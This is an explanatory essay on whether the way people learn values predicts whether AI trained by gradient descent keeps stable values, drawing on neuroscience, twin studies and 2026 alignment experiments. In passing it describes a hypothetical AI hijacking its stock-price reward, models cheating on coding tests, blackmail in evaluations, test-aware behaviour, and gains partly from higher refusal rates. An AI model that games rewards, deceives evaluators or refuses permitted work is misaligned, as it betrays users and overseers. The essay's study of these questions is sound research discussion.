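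Brain cells provide more direct evidence. Recent atlases of the whole brain show that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum, which have far more neurons, consist largely of repeated modules. This supports the idea of a general learning system attached to a more specialized innate one. It also makes the innate system look less simple than the word "crude" implies. Byrnes says he would not have used that word for the reward circuitry, which he thinks is intricate, though far less so than an adult's desires. But many cell types don't necessarily mean many drives for social or moral behavior, since the same structures also regulate breathing, temperature and sleep.

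Specialized drives and a learning cortex can therefore coexist. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone says he has thought since 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific cost functions, or innate measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex. If so, people would learn their values, but under detailed innate guidance. This is close to what Miller wants from a theory of values, and it doesn't require genes to locate a learned concept.

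Experiments that control experience would distinguish the possibilities best. If animals respond appropriately to a particular danger, relative or mate without having encountered anything similar, they probably have a specialized mechanism for it. Turner invents an example of the opposite case, in which adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly even though it has no sign that their senses can detect directly. If he is right, natural selection can't easily give frogs an innate fear of that undercurrent, though it might make them avoid waters where such currents are common. Finding inexperienced frogs that avoided only the deadly current would be evidence against his view.

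Researchers can't deliberately deprive children of experience, but some children grow up without sight or hearing. If concern for others depended entirely on an innate face detector, people blind from birth would lack that concern. If they develop it normally, either the drive to care about others has several innate inputs or they learn it from other rewards. To tell which, researchers would have to look at how early the concern appears and what the children had experienced by then.

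## What the human evidence implies for AI trained by gradient descent

Turner and Pope studied how people come to care about things partly because they hoped AI developers could use the answer. Some alignment researchers had started from idealized mathematical agents when asking how to build an AI that wants real diamonds. Turner replied that some people already care about diamonds, so at least one process produces such minds, and researchers can study it. He credits Pope with the habit of asking how people handle any given alignment problem.

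### The argument from stable human values

It is a further step to treat people as evidence about how AI training will turn out. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. People form their values largely by learning, starting from a fairly simple inherited reward system.
2. As people become more capable, they mostly keep caring about the same things.
3. So at least one learning process produces values that last while abilities grow.
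4. Training by gradient descent resembles that process in the ways that matter.
5. Trained AI systems can therefore hold stable values too.

Anyone who reasons from stable human values to stable AI values needs something like all five steps. Turner and Pope don't put their argument this way. When a commenter objected that human values are not particularly stable, Turner asked which part of his case depended on stability. He claims only that how people acquire values is better evidence about alignment than theories of idealized agents are.

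Whether people keep their values depends partly on what those values are compared with. Natural selection favored people who enjoyed sex because they had more children, and contraception now lets people have the enjoyment without the children. This is a large departure from what selection favored, but a small one from what people themselves wanted. Commenters on *the curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* disagree along similar lines. One says human values seem to have drifted as capabilities grew, pointing out that people now put care for others above purity. Another says human nature has not changed despite all our capabilities.

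Stable values in an AI are reassuring only if they are the right values to begin with. Imagine an AI that runs a company and is rewarded based on the stock price. While it is weak, it can raise the price only by running the company well. Once it is powerful, it can take over the system that reports the price. Its values were stable throughout, but they were never the ones its developers had in mind.

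People also gain abilities fastest in childhood, and Briley and Tucker-Drob found that personality is least stable then. Adults best keep their rank on personality traits relative to their peers when their abilities are growing slowly or declining. Nobody has become a thousand times more capable after their values were settled, so premise 2 covers only a narrow range of growth.

Turner has an argument that could extend the range. Suppose he could choose among pills that would each change his values, and he understood what each would do. He suggests that he wouldn't pick one that made his values almost completely different. An agent that chooses by its current values will usually protect them. This is a good reason to expect a capable mind to avoid deliberate changes it would regret. The argument applies less to gradual changes that the mind doesn't notice, or to conflicts among its values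 that it has to settle.

### Whether values are easier to learn than abilities

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by a different route. Many alignment researchers expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. Millidge thinks the opposite is more likely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about:

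- Checking a proof is much easier than finding one.
- The component that scores a language model's answers during training is often tiny compared with the model itself.
- Young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.
- People talk about values constantly, so a model that learns to predict human text learns about values almost for free.

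He admits that a system that optimizes hard against a learned score may find the score's flaws, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an AI that learns habits directly instead of planning.

The example of children supports him less than it seems to, because a child who knows what she wants is judging by her own desires, which may be quite different from her parents'. The other three points concern whether an AI can recognize good outcomes, which is different from valuing them. Critics mostly accept that it can recognize them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls it obvious that AI will be able to figure out what humans want, and says this was never in dispute.

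A more specific objection, made in 2026, is that contact with the world corrects a model's abilities but not its values. If training leaves a model with the false belief that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2, its code will eventually fail or its bridge design will collapse in a simulation, and it will have reason to find the mistake. A wish to make users depend on it would cause no such failure. The model may notice the wish, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on its other wishes. Millidge's optimism is therefore justified only if training gets the values nearly right at the start or developers keep correcting them.

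### What people have that a model lacks

Byrnes agrees that people learn their values, but he thinks they learn kindness only because of the rewards they are born with. He compares people with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and from this it learned to evaluate millions of board positions. If the signs were reversed, the same network, with the same starting parameters and learning procedure, would become an expert at losing.

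Byrnes guesses that the human reward function would fill dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, while an adult's preferences are vastly more complex. A newborn with a different reward function would grow into an adult with very different preferences. He considers the human reward function critical to human kindness and says nobody knows what it is.

One critic drew the opposite conclusion from the function's simplicity. He argued that if a few hundred lines are enough, evolution can't have had much trouble finding them, and many other simple functions would probably work too. Byrnes responded by asking him to write down one of those functions.

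A short function can still be hard to find. One that takes 1,000 bits to specify would fit into 125 characters of text, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities of that length. The disagreement is about how many of them would produce something like kindness. If kindness is heritable partly because people's reward functions differ, as Byrnes believes, then small changes to the function seem to make people somewhat more or less kind and seldom leave them indifferent to everyone. This is weak evidence that a reward function can be somewhat wrong and still produce kindness. But natural selection has removed many harmful variants, and two people's reward functions are surely far more alike than a person's and one an AI developer would write.

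Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, for example by making it easier to form alliances, and that other minds could get the same benefits in other ways, such as building a reputation for honesty or making their reasoning easy to inspect. Even minds that did adopt some of each other's goals would have to settle how much to adopt, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to punish. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these questions differently, and we might not recognize the result as kindness.

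Soares also suggests that people may feel for others because they use the same mental processes to model others as to model themselves, so that imagining someone's pain triggers something like pain. An AI with a different design might keep the two separate. He also worries that an AI that is kind only to people in front of its camera might notice the inconsistency when it reflects on its goals, and resolve it by dropping its kindness rather than extending it to everyone. Soares concedes that his specific examples are implausible and doesn't claim that AI will certainly lack empathy.

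Twin studies have found conflicting evidence on whether kindness is one inherited tendency or several, so they give only mixed support to his point about detail. They also don't measure what everyone shares, which matters more to his argument.

Language models are also a harder case for him than the minds he describes, because they learn from text in which people discuss patience, forgiveness and cheating at length. That text could supply most of the details, but it would not by itself make a model care about them.

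### Pope and Belrose's optimism

Pope and Nora Belrose argue that people will be able to control AI and that instilling human values in it will be easy. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's December 2023 reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes finds many of their arguments interesting but is much more pessimistic. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope won a $50,000 first prize earlier that year for an essay against the "sharp left turn," a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its behavior diverges from human values.

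Optimists and some of their critics agree that AI developers have advantages no parent has. They can inspect every parameter of a model, choose everything it sees, set its rewards, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Byrnes doubts that this gives them much control over the systems he worries about. Someone lying in bed can have an important idea about string theory with no new input, so controlling what a mind perceives doesn't fully control what it learns. And if an AI keeps learning after release, its developers will have tested a version that no longer exists. A defender of the essay answered that researchers can let a system keep learning during the tests. That would help with changes that show up quickly, but less with changes that appear only after years or in situations the researchers can't imitate.

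Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of AI. Byrnes is mainly concerned with "brain-like AGI," which nobody has built yet and which would learn from its own experience as people do. He points out that small groups of people have invented grammatical languages from scratch, so he thinks it is misleading to talk about human "training data." Language models, however, learn first from what people have already written. His claim that a mind needs the right rewards to become kind could be true of brain-like AGI and less true of a model that starts out by imitating kind people.

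### Starting points a model has instead of genes

A language model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and connected, is its closest equivalent to the large-scale layout of the cortex. No part of the architecture is designed to register another person's smile or pain.

Developers then pretrain the model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Although pretraining is a form of learning, it comes before the training meant to shape the model's conduct, so it provides a starting point for that later training, somewhat as genes do for a child's upbringing.

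Next come rewards that developers choose. Some are automatic, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If it gives answer *a* the score r(*a*) and answer *b* the score r(*b*), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers *a* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(*b*) − r(*a*)))

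If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

Nobody can give two genetically different children exactly the same experiences. With AI models, researchers can do almost exactly that.

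### The same lessons for different models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, started with ten leading reward models built from two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 27 questions about good things, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and 27 about bad things. Then they compared the rankings of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success") and communion (relationships, as in "friends").

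On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier analysis compared two reward models that the same developer had built from the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Love," while the Llama-based one preferred "Freedom." The choice of starting model accounted for 27% of the variation among the ten models' word rankings.

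That figure resembles a heritability, but it comes from only ten models in two families, so it is even weaker evidence about AI in general than a twin study is about humanity. The preference is also relative, since of the ten words that Llama-based models scored highest, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency.

The pretrained models differed in the same way before any preference training. To see whether the difference would last, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama model, using the same preference data and settings. The gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. More data reduced the gap, but overcoming most of it took about 100,000 pairs of answers. When they started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap with the other two.

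One-word answers are a narrow test of values. The models trained for the study were small, although existing Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters showed the same difference. The starting models had also had some training to follow instructions. Still, the preference data were identical, so the data can't explain the difference.

The result partly supports the argument from human values, because early learning can leave a model with leanings that survive later training, which is a kind of stability. It also weakens the argument, because nobody seems to have chosen these leanings, and training on human preferences, which is meant to give a model the values people want, only partly replaced them. Christian and colleagues write that reward models are "not a blank slate," a phrase Turner's critics also use. But the leanings in reward models come from human text, so inherited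 drives are evidently not the only source of lasting leanings.

### Good examples before further training

If early training leaves such lasting traces, developers might give a model good values by showing it the right documents early. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with a model about the size of its o4-mini. Between pretraining and later training, the researchers added 230,000 documents, totaling about 340 million words and word fragments. The documents, which included stories, news articles and lectures, were about AI systems facing a choice between good and bad conduct. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the AI behaved well, a second on documents in which it behaved badly, and a third on neither.

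All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. This experiment comes closer to testing premise 3 than the other two do, because the researchers tried to instill values first and then made the model more capable.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the good action most often. The differences were smaller than in earlier research by Tice and colleagues, whose models chose the good action about 75% of the time after good examples and 60% after bad ones.

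The effect didn't carry over to more realistic tests. In seven conversation tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone, but the copy trained on bad examples scored better on a test of concern for people's well-being. In tests where the model had to carry out tasks, the three copies had about the same average score. Further training changed the scores more than the documents did.

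OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct faster. It also cautions that the experiment used only one kind of document, that 340 million words and word fragments may be too few, and that documents mixed in earlier might have a more lasting effect. The models might also have behaved better because they noticed they were being tested.

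The two findings are compatible. Christian and colleagues looked at simple word choices for leanings that came from all of pretraining, which involves vastly more text than 230,000 documents. OpenAI added only those documents, continued with a different kind of training, and looked for effects in situations very different from the ones in the documents. Its experiment shows that a model can learn to pick the right answer in a quiz about AI conduct without behaving any better elsewhere, which is the weak point in the argument that an AI will behave well because good values are easy to learn. The experiment doesn't show that a model loses good values as it becomes more capable, since the documents may never have given it any that applied beyond similar stories.

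### Rewards for good behavior

Another group at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, changed the rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model used these descriptions to write conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer to each conversation. In one, a user is in a hurry to update the software of 620 working robots so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids the risky update or tries it on a few robots first.

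The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The tests in the table were separate from the training conversations.

| Conversations in the 5% | What earned a reward | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
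| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All 12 fields | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

In the main run, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Of the 53 differences, 30 were significant improvements and 3 were significant declines. The model trained on health conversations avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for a model given ordinary training, though none of those conversations were about code.

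This experiment gives some support to both camps. A small set of rewards in one field changed conduct in seemingly unrelated fields, as Pope and Millidge would hope. But the improvement vanished when the conversations stayed the same and only the reward changed, as Byrnes would expect. Here, the model needed the right rewards for how it handled situations that call for good judgment, not just exposure to them.

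Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by telling both models to act as a source of bad medical advice. The ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Asking both to be especially careful improved them by about the same amount, so the training hadn't just made the model harder to influence in general.

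They then trained models to give bad medical advice. A model with the special rewards lost 0.08 points on a general test of misconduct, while a comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that any long period of it might have made the first model's behavior harder to change, so the result can't be credited to the traits.

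Part of the improvement came from refusing more requests. The specially trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the ordinary model. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that both models answered were counted. On tests built from real users' conversations, the average gain was only 3.6 points, so the 9.1-point gain may overstate the benefit in practice. OpenAI was also testing its own method, partly with its own private tests.

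Jagadeesh and colleagues think beneficial behavior may come from a few broad tendencies. Twin researchers ask whether the same is true of kindness. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11. One common dimension explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The scores seem to have something in common, but much less than the word "aligned" implies, so a model that passes one test of good conduct may still fail another.

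### How much twins and adoptees add

Twin and adoption studies shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether kindness needs inherited machinery, because whatever everyone shares adds nothing to heritability.

The same limit applies to a hopeful argument from human differences. A defender of Turner and Pope's approach argues that people vary enormously in how much they care about others, and that picking out the most caring person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If so little selection makes such a large difference, developers who understood the process could presumably produce a much larger one.

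The most caring person in a thousand would be about three standard deviations above average. With a heritability of 0.50, genetic differences would account for about half of that lead on average, and with a heritability of 0.25, about a quarter. In the earlier example, everyone starts with 10 points of caring and the standard deviation is 1.4, so this person scores about 14, and 10 of those points come from whatever all people have in common. Selecting among people shows how to get from 10 to 14, but an AI developer first has to get from 0 to 10.

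Twin studies are more informative about stability, and their findings on it mildly weaken the argument. Genes account for more than half of the stability of adults' personality. If Byrnes is right about why, people's values last partly because the same inherited rewards keep restoring them.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose chance events shift a person's attitude each year by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each year the person also moves a tenth of the way back toward the attitude that suits them. In the long run, the attitude stays within a standard deviation of about 0.23 of that point. Without the pull, the shifts add up, and after 50 years the standard deviation is about 0.71, three times as large. (The first figure is the square root of 0.01/0.19, and the second is the square root of 50 × 0.01.)

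An AI that keeps learning would need a similar pull. Developers could provide one by continuing to reward the conduct they want, but any flaws in those rewards would then affect where the system settles. Models whose parameters stay fixed after release don't drift this way, although new situations can still bring out conduct that nobody saw in training. The human evidence suggests that one good upbringing may not be enough for a mind that keeps learning under other rewards. This evidence is only suggestive, because genes could instead contribute to stability through health, looks or chosen surroundings, and because personality isn't the same as values.

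Adoption studies are weak evidence about whether developers can shape a model's character. The Colorado adoptees hardly resembled their adoptive parents in personality, but developers, unlike parents, control nearly all of the rewards during training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues changed a model's conduct in many areas with 5% of them. The Minnesota and Swedish results, in which parents still influenced political attitudes and voting decades later, are not a reason to expect developers to succeed either.

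Twin and adoption studies provide no evidence about minds that can rewrite themselves, that are far more powerful than everyone around them, or that learned about people without growing up among them. The difference in power may matter especially. Critics of Turner's approach note that people live among others of roughly equal strength and often treat animals badly. Turner's supporters answer that parents love children who are entirely in their power, and that some people give up meat for animals' sake. But parental love probably depends on inherited mechanisms, so it supports the critics' case as much as Turner's.

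The remaining uncertainty is mostly about premise 4, whether gradient descent resembles human learning in the ways that matter. Experiments on models can address that much better than research on families can. A direct test would instill values with rewards, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, then train the model on ordinary tasks until it was far more capable, and compare it with a model given only the ordinary training. OpenAI's midtraining experiment followed that order, but used documents instead of rewards, and found no consistent benefit outside situations like those in the documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed the rewards with the ordinary training, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last once the rewards stopped.
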